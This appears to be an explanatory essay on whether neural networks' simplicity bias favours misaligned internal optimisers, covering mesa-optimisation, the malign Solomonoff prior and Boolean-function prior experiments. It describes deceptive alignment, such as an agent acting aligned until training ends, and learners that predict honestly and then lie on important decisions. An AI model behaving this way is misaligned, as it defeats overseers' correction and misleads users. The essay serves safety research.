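# Simplicity priors in neural networks and the risk of misaligned internal optimisers

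## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights step by step until the network does well on a set of examples. In a large network, very many settings of the weights do equally well on these examples but can behave quite differently on new inputs. A training procedure's inductive bias is whatever makes it end at one of these settings rather than another, and a simplicity prior is an inductive bias towards simple solutions. AI safety researchers have asked whether a simplicity prior makes a network more or less likely to run its own search towards an objective that its developers did not choose.

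In *Open question* (May 2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that "almost all realistic learning procedures involve a strong simplicity prior". (AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) His example was weight sharing, in which a network uses one weight in many places. Christiano labelled the short post very informal, and the quoted sentence is easy to misread on its own.

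Christiano imagined someone searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past, then relying on it for future predictions. The search might find what he called a daemon, an algorithm with its own aims that predicts well only because doing so happens to serve them. Under different conditions, good prediction may no longer serve those aims, and the daemon's outputs would then serve them at the user's expense. He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a task can be a daemon, and suspected that it cannot. A circuit here is a set of logic gates without loops. Each gate operates once, so the circuit's size measures how much computation a solution takes rather than how long the solution takes to describe.

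He mentioned simplicity priors to explain why he thought the circuit question mattered little in itself. Realistic training favours solutions that need little computation, but it also favours solutions with short descriptions, which a proof about small circuits would not cover. He still thought the question was worth pursuing because it resembles more important ones.

Christiano did not claim that daemons are too complicated to get past a preference for simplicity, although a reader who saw the sentence alone could take that reassurance from it. In the same post he called himself "pretty convinced" that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an ideal learner that favours programs purely for being short. He also suspected that some more realistic procedures have a different form of the problem, and gave human evolution as an example. He reached no conclusion about neural networks.

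### Optimisers inside trained networks

More exact terms have since replaced the word "daemon". In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. A training algorithm fits the definition, since it searches through settings of the weights. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap itself does none.

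A trained network can be like the bottle cap and consist of rules of thumb that training has tuned, or it can run a search each time it receives an input. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind of network a mesa-optimiser; a plainer name is internal optimiser. The term refers to the whole network and the algorithm it runs, not to a small agent hidden among the weights.

The definition concerns internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a network meets it. Two networks may give the same outputs while only one of them searches. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the host, Daniel Filan, asked Hubinger how often trained networks are internal optimisers. Hubinger replied that he had no idea, but guessed that most systems of the time were not.

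When a network is an internal optimiser, we need to distinguish two objectives. The training objective is what training selects for, and programmers specify it. The internal objective is what the network's own search optimises for. Nobody specifies it, and it is whatever objective training happened to find that produced good scores.

Hubinger and colleagues use a maze example to illustrate the gap between the training objective and an agent's internal objective. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The training objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An internal objective that gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise yields the same score in every training maze. The experimenter then moves the agent to mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. If the agent reliably goes to the blue door, it is robustly aligned. If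 it reliably goes to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, meaning its internal objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not beyond it. The agent may also get lost, which is a more familiar kind of failure because a lost agent does not competently pursue any objective.

More training in mazes with red doors will not distinguish an agent that seeks doors from one that seeks red things. Hubinger argued on AXRP that when two models behave alike throughout training, inductive bias determines which one emerges. This is why a simplicity prior matters to safety. If "red" is simpler to represent than "door", the prior makes the red-seeking agent more likely.

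Deceptive alignment is a special case of pseudo-alignment. A deceptively aligned model represents both the training objective and the fact that training will alter the model if it scores badly. It performs well in order to preserve a different objective, whereas the red-seeking agent does well in training by coincidence.

Hubinger and colleagues give an example on a 3×3 grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, while the agent's internal objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can modify the agent only after each of the first two of five episodes. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, it gets there only once, because training then replaces its objective with A. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three. The agent therefore does best by its internal objective if it looks aligned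 until training ends and then goes to B.

The example makes the strong assumption that the agent has full knowledge of this arrangement. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective must extend across training updates. The model must represent the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end at some point. The argument is theoretical. The paper reports no experiment in which a model met these conditions, and its authors described their work as speculative.

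### What counts as simple

Claims about simplicity depend on how it is measured. The most common measure here is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) applies it to networks by imagining a sender who knows the inputs and correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a trained network's weights, followed by a correction for each example where the network's output is inaccurate. Under the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. A more elaborate network needs more bits for its weights but fewer for corrections.

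The number of bits needed to describe a weight depends on the code that the sender and receiver have agreed to use. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a value that has probability p, so a value with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. A prior over weights therefore determines how many bits each weight takes, and in this sense a preference for short descriptions is a prior.

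The length of an object's description depends on the code used to write it. The length of the shortest program that produces an object is its Kolmogorov complexity, which no general procedure can compute. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as the size of the weights, their number, or how far the network's table of inputs and outputs can be compressed. These measures can disagree. On AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger under which measures optimisers are simple, mentioning the size of the weights and the number of layers. Hubinger said he did not know. He expected search to be fairly easy to write in weights, but agreed that a preference for few layers would count against it, because a search needs several steps in sequence.

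### How weight sharing works

A layer that turns a 28 by 28 pixel image into another image of the same size has 784 inputs and 784 output units. If the layer is dense, each output unit has a separate connection to every pixel, so the layer has 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. If each output unit instead takes input only from the 3 by 3 patch of pixels around its own position, the layer has 784 × 9 = 7,056 connections, counting the parts of patches that overhang the edge. If the nine weights are also the same at every position, the layer has only 9 weights, which engineers call a filter. These counts leave out the constant that designers usually add to each unit.

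The last step cut the description from 7,056 numbers to 9 but saved no computation, because the layer still does a multiplication for every connection. A circuit that did the same job would need a separate copy of the filter at each position, even though the copies are identical. Weight sharing is therefore a good example of Christiano's point that real training differs from a search for small circuits, since a network with a short description can still need a large circuit.

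*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network that reads handwritten zip codes. Its first layer has four maps of 24 by 24 units. Each unit takes input from a 5 by 5 patch of the image, and all 576 units in a map share the same 26 weights, 25 for the patch and one for an added constant. The layer's 59,904 connections therefore use only 104 different weights. The whole network has 98,442 connections and 2,578 independent parameters.

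Le Cun and colleagues shared weights across an image because a detector that is useful in one part is likely to be useful in others. Their general design principle was to use as few free parameters as possible without reducing the network's computing power too much, and they argued that a fully connected network able to do the task would have far too many parameters to generalise. Weights can also be shared over time, as in a recurrent network, which processes its input in successive steps and applies the same weights at each one.

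Hubinger and colleagues list weight sharing, penalties on the weights and sparse connections among the sources of simplicity bias. They distinguish these explicit devices from networks' implicit bias towards fitting simple functions even without a penalty. This distinction matters for reading Christiano's example. Designers choose Le Cun's kind of weight sharing before training begins. It rules out every network whose copies differ, but does not by itself favour any of the remaining networks over the others.

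### Sharing as a prior over weights

A version of weight sharing that does express a preference dates from 1992. Nowlan and Hinton (1992), in *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, left every weight free to take its own value and made it cheaper for weights to resemble one another. Training then minimises a sum:

cost = misfit to the data + complexity of the weights

A common choice for the complexity term is the sum of the squared weights, which pulls each weight towards zero. It corresponds to a prior in the shape of a single bell curve centred on zero. Nowlan and Hinton used a mixture of several bell curves, whose centres, widths and proportions adapt during training. If πⱼ is the proportion of curve j and pⱼ(wᵢ) the density that this curve gives to weight wᵢ, the complexity is

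−Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(wᵢ)

A set of weights has low complexity under this formula when the weights fall into tight clusters. A curve that accounts for most of the density at a given weight pulls that weight towards the curve's centre, and the pull strengthens as the curve narrows. As the weights gather, the curve can narrow further. A group of weights may therefore end up with almost the same value without anyone having chosen the group beforehand.

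Nowlan and Hinton's conference paper on the method, *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, includes an experiment that also shows what an inductive bias does. The network received ten random bits followed by the same ten bits shifted one place left or right, with the end bit wrapping round, and had to report the direction of the shift. It was trained in three ways, each of which fitted all of the only 100 training examples. On the test cases, ordinary training got 67.3% right, training with an earlier penalty designed to remove small weights got 89.8%, and training with a mixture of ten curves got 97.1%. Since the training scores were the same, the difference on new inputs came from the preference among solutions.

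Nowlan and Hinton chose this task because its good solutions contain many repeated weights, and they kept the training set small so that the penalty could help as much as possible. In their other test, predicting yearly sunspot numbers, the method also did better than its rivals, but the weights settled into a pattern close to two bell curves, both centred on zero, with little repetition. How much a simplicity prior helps depends on whether the task's good solutions are simple in the sense that the prior favours.

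### Three separate questions

The risk that concerned Christiano has three parts, and a simplicity prior could make some more likely and others less likely. The questions are whether simplicity favours an internal optimiser over a network without search, a wrong objective over the training objective, and deception over honest pursuit of the training objective. A prior that made internal optimisers common but nearly always gave them the training objective would be much less worrying than one that made them rare and nearly always deceptive.

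The question about search is about algorithms. The answer depends on whether a search procedure is a shorter way to produce good outputs than a collection of rules, by whatever measure training favours, and on whether training can reach a search procedure by small steps.

A network can learn the wrong objective without doing any search. An image classifier that has learned to go by colour when its developers meant shape has the same fault as the red-seeking agent. An experiment can therefore show which of two rules a network tends to learn without showing whether the network is an optimiser. A simplicity prior helps on tasks where the intended rule is the shorter one and does harm where a substitute is shorter. Hubinger and colleagues expected harm in most cases because far more wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data, so some of the wrong ones will probably be shorter.

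A deceptive agent needs more than a wrong objective. The objective "reach something red" may be very short, but the agent must also know about its own training and be able to plan around it. Whether the whole model is simpler than an honest one depends on how much complexity this knowledge and planning ability add, and on how much of them a capable model would have anyway.

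## The shortest program: what a pure simplicity prior selects

Solomonoff induction is the ideal learner for which Christiano considered daemons a real problem. It predicts the next symbol in a sequence by combining the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Nobody can run it, the arguments about it are theoretical, and it differs from neural-network training in many ways. However, its only built-in bias is towards shorter programs, so it shows what a simplicity prior selects on its own.

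### Weighting programs by length

The method considers every program for a fixed general-purpose computer (in the theory, a universal Turing machine). A program that is L bits long gets the weight

2⁻ᴸ

New data rule out every program whose output contradicts them, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of someone who has seen 0101. To predict the next bit, this person compares the total weight of all programs whose output begins 01010 with the total for 01011. A program that repeats 01 forever is very short, while one that breaks the pattern at the fifth bit also needs an instruction for the break. If that instruction takes 10 bits, the repeating program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the other.

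A program's length depends on the language it is written in, but switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. This number can be large, so priors based on different languages may give the same program very different weights.

Running time has no effect on a program's weight. A program that takes longer than the age of the universe to run has the same weight as one of the same length that finishes instantly. A longer computation can even have a shorter description, since "repeat 10¹⁰⁰ times" takes fewer symbols than "repeat 48,271,936,205 times".

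No procedure can calculate the exact weights, because some programs run forever without printing anything more and no general test identifies them. *Learning Universal Predictors*, a paper on approximating the method, calls this a significant barrier and mentions several practical substitutes, including one that accounts for running time.

### How a good predictor could mislead its user

In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior may be malign. A prior is malign if agents inside its highest-weighted programs choose some of the predictions to influence whoever relies on them. Xu's post expands the argument and adds rough numerical estimates.

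The shortest program for a task may do it in a roundabout way. Xu imagines a programming language, python^10, in which programmers must type every character of ordinary Python ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. For nearly every task, the shortest python^10 program therefore spells out exec with each letter repeated ten times and puts an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If python^10 had security features that Python lacks, these short programs would bypass them.

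Xu then considers a learner that predicts what a person will type. One program might simulate the person and their surroundings. Another might simulate the whole universe from its beginning and pick out the person's keystrokes. The universe's starting conditions are probably simpler than those of any part of the Earth, and a pure simplicity prior doesn't penalise the extra computation, but the program needs many bits to locate the person. A third program might take an indirect route, like the one through exec, by simulating a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and pass on the keystrokes.

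To estimate how short such a program could be, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few fixed rules. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written versions of 6 to 96 bytes. Xu allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for an 8 by 8 starting pattern from which intelligent life might develop, and 2 for an instruction about which cell to read and how often. Xu estimates a total of perhaps 16 bytes, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000. By comparison, Xu guesses that the observations available before an important decision contain at least a million bytes. Xu does not show that any 8 by 8 pattern would lead to intelligent life, and admits to not being an expert.

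Agents in such a universe could work out its laws, notice that they are simple, and conclude that their universe carries weight in a Solomonoff prior that someone elsewhere may be using. If they wanted influence in other universes, they could identify the cells that a short program would be most likely to read, and write predictions there. Accurate predictions would keep their program consistent with the data until a decision came up that mattered to them, and they could then write a false one.

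The agents could concentrate on the predictions that matter to them. Xu suggests that they might care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, those with a version of the prior that favours them, and only one decision in a thousand within those universes. They could then give each of these cases a billion to a trillion times more weight, which is equivalent to making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter.

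### Hubinger's shorter version

Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives a version of the argument that doesn't involve other universes. Many short programs combine a powerful search with a very simple objective, and Hubinger expects the shortest solution to a sufficiently complex task to be one of them. Many of these programs would do well in training because they would gain from being selected, for example by being able to act later against the people who selected them. Most objectives, especially very simple ones, are not the intended one, so Hubinger concludes that the shortest program is unlikely to be aligned.

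This argument leads to worrying answers about search, deception and wrong objectives, but it supports some better than others. The claim about search depends on the prior not penalising computation, because a program that lists every possible plan and keeps the highest-scoring one needs only a few lines but might run for longer than the universe has existed. The claim about wrong objectives again rests on how many there are, and it is plausible as long as the intended objective is not unusually short.

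Deception also requires knowledge of the training process. A very short program has no room to store this knowledge, so it would have to infer it from its data or by simulating a world. Xu describes how this might happen, while Hubinger assumes in his summary that it does. Hubinger also notes that the example does not straightforwardly carry over to actual machine learning systems.

### Is the malign program really shorter?

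Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and later turn malign without extra instructions for the change. The agents it simulates decide to change their behaviour, and their reasoning follows from the laws and starting conditions already in the program. The switch therefore adds nothing to the program's length, but this does not show that the agents' universe has a shorter description than an honest program.

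Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, compares the two costs. Wyeth calls the universe where someone uses the prior Predictoria, and the universe whose inhabitants want to influence it Adversaria. The inhabitants of Adversaria run simulations of Predictoria and can interfere with them after important decisions. Wyeth quotes a calculation by Wei Dai, who took part in the same debate, for the case where both universes have the same laws of physics. In bits, the two descriptions cost:

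- honest program: laws of physics + starting conditions of Predictoria + location of the observer in Predictoria
- malign program: laws of physics + starting conditions of Adversaria + location of the simulation in Adversaria

The sum does not include Adversaria's computers or its inhabitants' plans, because they arise when the program runs the laws forward. The two totals may therefore be close.

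Wyeth explained how Adversaria might save bits in specifying where the data come from. An honest program must specify that its data come from a sensor on a robot rather than from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The inhabitants of Adversaria would simulate only places with decision-makers, so a program that contains them doesn't need to specify most of this information separately. Wyeth was unsure whether this would save enough bits to offset those needed to describe Adversaria.

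Wyeth had previously rejected the whole argument, arguing that a learner that reasons correctly should take the possibility of a simulation exactly as seriously as the evidence warrants. The post explains that Wyeth's view changed because Solomonoff induction gives no special weight to hypotheses in which its data reach a computer that makes predictions, even though anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of that universe. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that its data reach such a computer, which people take for granted, and a malign program may be able to avoid using those bits.

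The post also lists what Adversaria would need. It must be simple and must evolve intelligent life fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment may take many bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enough computing power for the simulations. If several such universes exist, their inhabitants may have to coordinate without being able to model one another well. Predictoria must be computable, and preferably simple, or Adversaria would have to run far more simulations to include it. Wyeth saw no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guessed that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

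Xu considers whether the influence of agents with different aims would cancel out. Weight falls exponentially with program length, so the simplest universe might dominate all the others. Even if 100 universes had equal weight and different aims, the agents in each could act with a probability of 1% and let the others act the rest of the time. The replies to Wyeth's list and to the cancellation objection both describe ways the agents could succeed, but neither establishes how many bits these strategies would require.

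### What the agents would have to know

The agents must also control the cells that the program reads. Life in the Game of Life would appear long after the start, so it could not affect anything the program had already read. Xu, following Christiano, replies that an honest program also needs a complicated rule to find the right sensor at the right time. Making the program start reading late may add few bits to its length if the starting time is a large number with a short description. But the inhabitants of a simulated universe cannot see which cells the program copies to its output. They can only guess that it uses a simple rule, and write to many likely places at once.

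The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic objection in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, while the agents live inside an ordinary program. According to nostalgebraist, they therefore cannot simulate a universe in which someone uses the prior, or reason about its use well enough to exploit their influence over it. They could simulate someone who uses a computable substitute, but people who need an answer in a reasonable time would choose one that favours fast programs. A program that simulates a universe until life evolves is extremely slow and would get little weight, so the agents would be unable to influence such a substitute.

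One commenter replied by giving the example of an expert, one of ten advising a government, who can guess how officials decide whom to trust and exploit this without building a copy of the government. The commenter added that a theory about idealised learners may reasonably assume that the agents find a good approximation. nostalgebraist replied that an idealisation has to be good enough for the particular conclusion drawn from it.

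The example of the expert shows that rough knowledge is enough for some kinds of influence. But the agents need more than rough knowledge of who uses the prior and why, because their program loses weight whenever they mispredict the sequence. Before they can mislead anyone about a camera in another universe, they have to predict what that camera records about as well as the best honest program does.

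Other contributors think that the malignity argument does not depend on the details of Solomonoff induction. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, writes that the part about Solomonoff induction is "not particularly load-bearing" and that a more general argument can replace it. A reviewer of Xu's post reached a similar view and named three things that would be enough for a learner to have: a bias towards simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and the reasoning ability to work out which kinds of universe would simulate it and what their inhabitants want.

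The reviewer argued that a penalty on slow programs would not remove the problem, because the learner only has to reason about the other universe, not run it. The reviewer expected the argument to apply to neural networks too, and Xu reports that Christiano has made roughly the same argument about their implicit prior. The reviewer supported this expectation with an informal story and left a formal analysis for the future. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of ten posts on the subject, lists none more recent than Wyeth's.

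### What the error bound limits

Solomonoff proved a limit on how much the method can err in total. A simple case shows why such a limit exists. Suppose that an honest program K bits long predicts a sequence perfectly. It starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ and never drops out, so the probability that the learner gives to the whole true sequence cannot fall below 2⁻ᴷ. Each prediction costs −log₂ p bits, as in an efficient code, where p is the probability that the learner gave to the bit that actually came next. If M stands for the learner's probabilities and xₜ for the bit at step t, the costs add up to at most K:

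Σₜ −log₂ M(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ≤ K

A learner that gives the true bit a probability of only 1/1,024 incurs a loss of 10 bits. If K is 1,000, it can make at most 100 such mistakes, however long it runs. Solomonoff's theorem also covers sequences with a random element, and limits the expected sum of the squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones.

Another reviewer of Xu's post argued from this guarantee that enough data would remove the malign influence, because agents who make false predictions lose weight and cannot keep their influence for long in any computable world. The reviewer acknowledged that the guarantee does not apply if the learner's own predictions affect what happens next, since the world then contains Solomonoff induction and is no longer computable. This exception covers most predictions that people act on.

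Even where the guarantee holds, it limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Suppose the shortest honest program is 1,000 bits long, a malign program is 990 bits long, and no other program has significant weight. The two programs make the same correct predictions for a million steps, so their relative weights don't change, and the malign program still has 1,024 times the weight of the honest one. It then gives a false answer to an important question. The learner assigns this answer a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

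The mistake adds about 10 bits to the learner's loss, well within the limit of 1,000. Once the true answer arrives, the learner rules out the malign program for good, but by then someone may have acted on the false answer. A commenter on the review pointed out that agents could also wait for important decisions on which the learner never gets feedback, where a false answer carries no penalty. The commenter still thought malignity was unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, because a learner would be vulnerable only if its hypotheses contained agents much more capable than itself, which developers have other reasons to avoid.

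The timing problem also affects a version of the method that a computer could run in principle. A commenter on Wyeth's post described a learner that considers only programs up to a maximum length and running time, and satisfies a similar error bound. These limits would usually exclude programs that simulate a universe like ours. Another participant replied that the learner might instead find a program that is itself an efficient learning algorithm. If this algorithm had goals, it could predict well for as long as necessary and choose when to make a false prediction. It could also mislead the user about options the user is unlikely to choose, since nobody would check those predictions. This example is closer to the internal optimisers that Hubinger and colleagues describe, and it does not depend on other universes.

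### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed a way to handle the problem of timing in imitation learning, where a system learns to act as a human demonstrator would. Their learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to that action, and it hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

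For example, suppose one plausible hypothesis gives the action "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, while another gives "left" 0.3 and "right" 0.7. The learner goes left with probability 0.3, goes right with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.6. A malign hypothesis can therefore no longer determine by itself when the learner errs. If an accurate hypothesis in the set gives a harmful action a very low probability, the learner will almost never take that action without asking. Each answer gives the learner evidence against the hypotheses that were wrong, so it asks less often as it learns.

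The protection depends on how little weight a program can have and still count as plausible. In the example with programs of 990 and 1,000 bits, the honest program has about 0.1% of the weight, so a learner that ignored everything below 1% would leave it out. A commenter on Xu's post thought that such methods stop working once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the probability, an advantage of about 30 bits. Xu's guesses about the agents' ability to concentrate on important cases imply an advantage of 30 to 40 bits from this source alone. If those guesses were right, the learner would need an extremely low threshold and would have to ask about many more disagreements.

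Hubinger objected that the proposal assumes a global Bayesian search, in which the learner has access to all the hypotheses and their probabilities. Ordinary neural-network training has only one setting of the network's parameters at a time. If training arrives at a malign model, there is no honest model alongside it whose disagreement would prompt a request for help.

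## Boolean-function networks: the simplicity prior that real networks have

A neural network's prior over functions is implicit, but researchers can measure it by drawing the weights at random, recording which function the network computes, and repeating this many times. The share of draws that produce a function f is an estimate of its prior probability, P(f). A group at the University of Oxford did this with very small networks and found that P(f) falls roughly exponentially as f becomes more complex.

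### A network with 128 possible inputs

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, used a network that computes Boolean functions, with seven inputs and one output that are each 0 or 1. Seven bits have 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. The network had two hidden layers of 40 units each, enough to express almost all of them.

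If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ and no feasible sample would contain the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by how often they appeared, in samples of up to 10 billion draws, and found that the function at rank r had a probability close to

1 / (128 × ln 2 × r)

This formula has no adjustable parameters and gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the rarest about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. Most of that range is extrapolation, since a sample of 10 billion provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10 billion. Changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference.

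The group measured the complexity of each 128-bit string with a Lempel-Ziv measure. Such measures, which are related to common file-compression methods, scan a string from left to right and count the new patterns. The table of a function that copies its first input can be written as 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which contains very few patterns, while a table filled in by tossing a coin contains many. Every high-probability function had low complexity. Probability also tracked the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, and two measures of how easily the output changes when the input does. These measures correlated with one another but did not always agree.

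### Why common functions are simple

A result from algorithmic information theory, the field that studies description length, led the group to expect this pattern. For many kinds of map from random inputs to outputs, it sets an upper limit on each output's probability:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f.

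The limit holds because anyone who knew the network's architecture and the distribution of its initial weights could in principle work out the probability of every function and use these probabilities to build an efficient code. Such a code needs few bits for a common function, and describing the network adds only a fixed number of bits, so a function that appears often has a short description.

A function may have a short description and still be rare, because few settings of the network's weights produce it. The limit would hold even for a network that could compute only constants. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore note that the theory proves what form a map's bias takes if it has one, but not that the map is biased. The evidence that networks have a strong bias comes from the sampling.

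They also tested a larger network, with four layers and the kind of weight sharing that Le Cun used, on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. With random weights, the network assigns a category to each image. They compared the probability of each labelling with an estimate of its complexity, based on how densely the boundaries between categories are packed around the images. The more probable labellings were again the simpler ones.

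### Weakening the bias on purpose

These results did not show whether the simplicity bias makes networks do well on new inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, pointed out that earlier researchers had usually been unable to change the bias much, so some other property of the networks could have explained their performance.

They found that they could change the preference for simple functions through the activation function, the fixed function that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. Many networks use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The group used tanh, an S-shaped function whose output always lies between −1 and 1. They drew the initial weights from a bell curve centred on zero and varied its width from 1 to 8. When the curve is wide, many weights are large and push the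 outputs of the tanh units close to −1 or 1. Small differences between inputs then tend to grow from layer to layer, and the preference weakens. In ReLU networks, the width made almost no difference.

The networks had ten layers of 40 units and the same seven inputs as before. For each width, the group drew 100 million random settings to measure the prior. They then chose target functions of varying complexity, trained networks on 64 of the 128 input patterns until every training answer was correct, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given set of 64 training answers, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better on the test than guessing.

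On simple targets, networks with width 1 made far fewer test errors than networks with width 8. The group repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points for each of three targets. At width 1, the function the networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target. At width 8, they typically learned functions more complex than the target. The advantage of width 1 shrank as the targets became more complex, and both widths did badly on very complex targets. The simplicity bias helps because the targets people care about tend to have structure.

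### Why a strong bias can be too weak

Even the networks of width 8 are strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. These networks still generalise poorly because complex functions far outnumber simple ones.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Suppose each of them has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α is the strength of the bias. The probability of drawing some function with complexity K is then the number of functions times the probability of each:

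P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

If α is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If α is 0.8, a given function with complexity 20 is 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) times as likely as a given function with complexity 120. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions with complexity 120, so a draw is about a million times as likely to have complexity 120 as complexity 20.

The measured P(K) was nearly flat at width 1 and heavily weighted towards complex functions at width 8. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, says that even a modest loss of simplicity bias can greatly reduce performance.

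A flat P(K) also makes the claim that "networks prefer simple solutions" more precise. Before training, a network of this kind is about as likely to compute a fairly complex function as a very simple one. Each individual simple function is more likely than each individual complex one, by just enough to offset the smaller number of simple functions. The formula has the same form as the one that weights programs in Solomonoff induction, although here K refers to how far a table of outputs can be compressed.

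In another test, with 100 training patterns, the group discarded every solution above a chosen level of complexity. If this ceiling was lower than the target's own complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. They did best when the ceiling matched the target. As the ceiling rose further, an unbiased learner's errors grew linearly, while those of the width 1 networks hardly changed. These networks could have reached more complex solutions but almost never did. In 10,000 samples, the group found no width 1 solutions above a complexity of about 70 and no width 8 solutions below it.

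The same pattern appeared with images. The group trained tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. A wider spread of initial weights and additional layers, which both weaken the bias, led to more errors on new images. Replacing 25% or 50% of the digits' labels with wrong ones made the task more complex and reduced the advantage of the more biased networks. These systems were too large for the group's Boolean-function calculations, so the claim that the same explanation applies to them is an argument from similarity.

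All these experiments weaken the bias. Mingard and colleagues could not strengthen it significantly, so we can't tell from their results what a network with a much stronger simplicity prior would learn.

### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

The prior describes networks before training, but developers use trained networks. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples, calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. This process could in principle have strong biases of its own.

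One way to find out is to compare gradient descent with a method whose only bias is the prior. This method draws random weights repeatedly and keeps only the networks that answer every training example correctly. The remaining functions keep their relative probabilities, just as programs do in Solomonoff induction when new data rule out their rivals. This would take far too long in practice, but researchers can estimate the result. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by three members of the group and Joar Skalse, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, which found that gradient descent and random sampling reach the same functions with roughly the same probabilities, for many datasets and architectures.

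In their own experiments, the group used this idea to predict what trained networks would learn. A function that gives the wrong output for 10% of all inputs has about a 0.1% chance (0.9⁶⁴) of fitting 64 random training examples. For each level of complexity, they took the five functions closest to the target, averaged their chances of fitting the training data, and multiplied the result by P(K). The resulting distribution closely matched the complexities of the functions that gradient descent found, at both widths, for three targets and several sizes of training set. Using one or 50 functions at each level instead of five made little difference.

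A likely explanation is that the regions of weight space that compute different functions vary in size by many orders of magnitude, and gradient descent is much more likely to reach a large region than a tiny one. A function's prior probability is, in effect, the size of its region. Valle Pérez and colleagues had assumed something like this in 2018, and noted that networks also generalise well when trained with quite different methods, including some that don't use gradients.

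Many arguments about internal optimisers are based on which solution the prior favours, not on how training reaches it. This is reasonable only if path dependence is low, meaning that the final result depends little on the order in which the network learned things. A close match between gradient descent and random sampling is evidence for low path dependence, because random sampling involves no learning order.

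However, the match is approximate, and the direct evidence comes from networks much smaller than current language models. Mingard and colleagues address why large networks generalise at all, which they distinguish from how to make a good network better. They expect gradient descent to matter more for the second question. It probably lets networks develop useful internal features, and they think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training method adds. An internal optimiser in a language model might come from those biases rather than from the prior over random weights.

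The comparison also identifies functions only by their outputs. Gradient descent and random sampling could produce networks that have identical outputs but tend to work differently inside.

### The parts of the network that create the bias

The seven-input networks do not use weight sharing, so each weight belongs to a single connection and is used only once per forward pass. They still have a strong simplicity bias, so the bias does not depend on weight sharing, which was Christiano's example. Weight sharing may strengthen the bias, but these experiments do not measure its effect.

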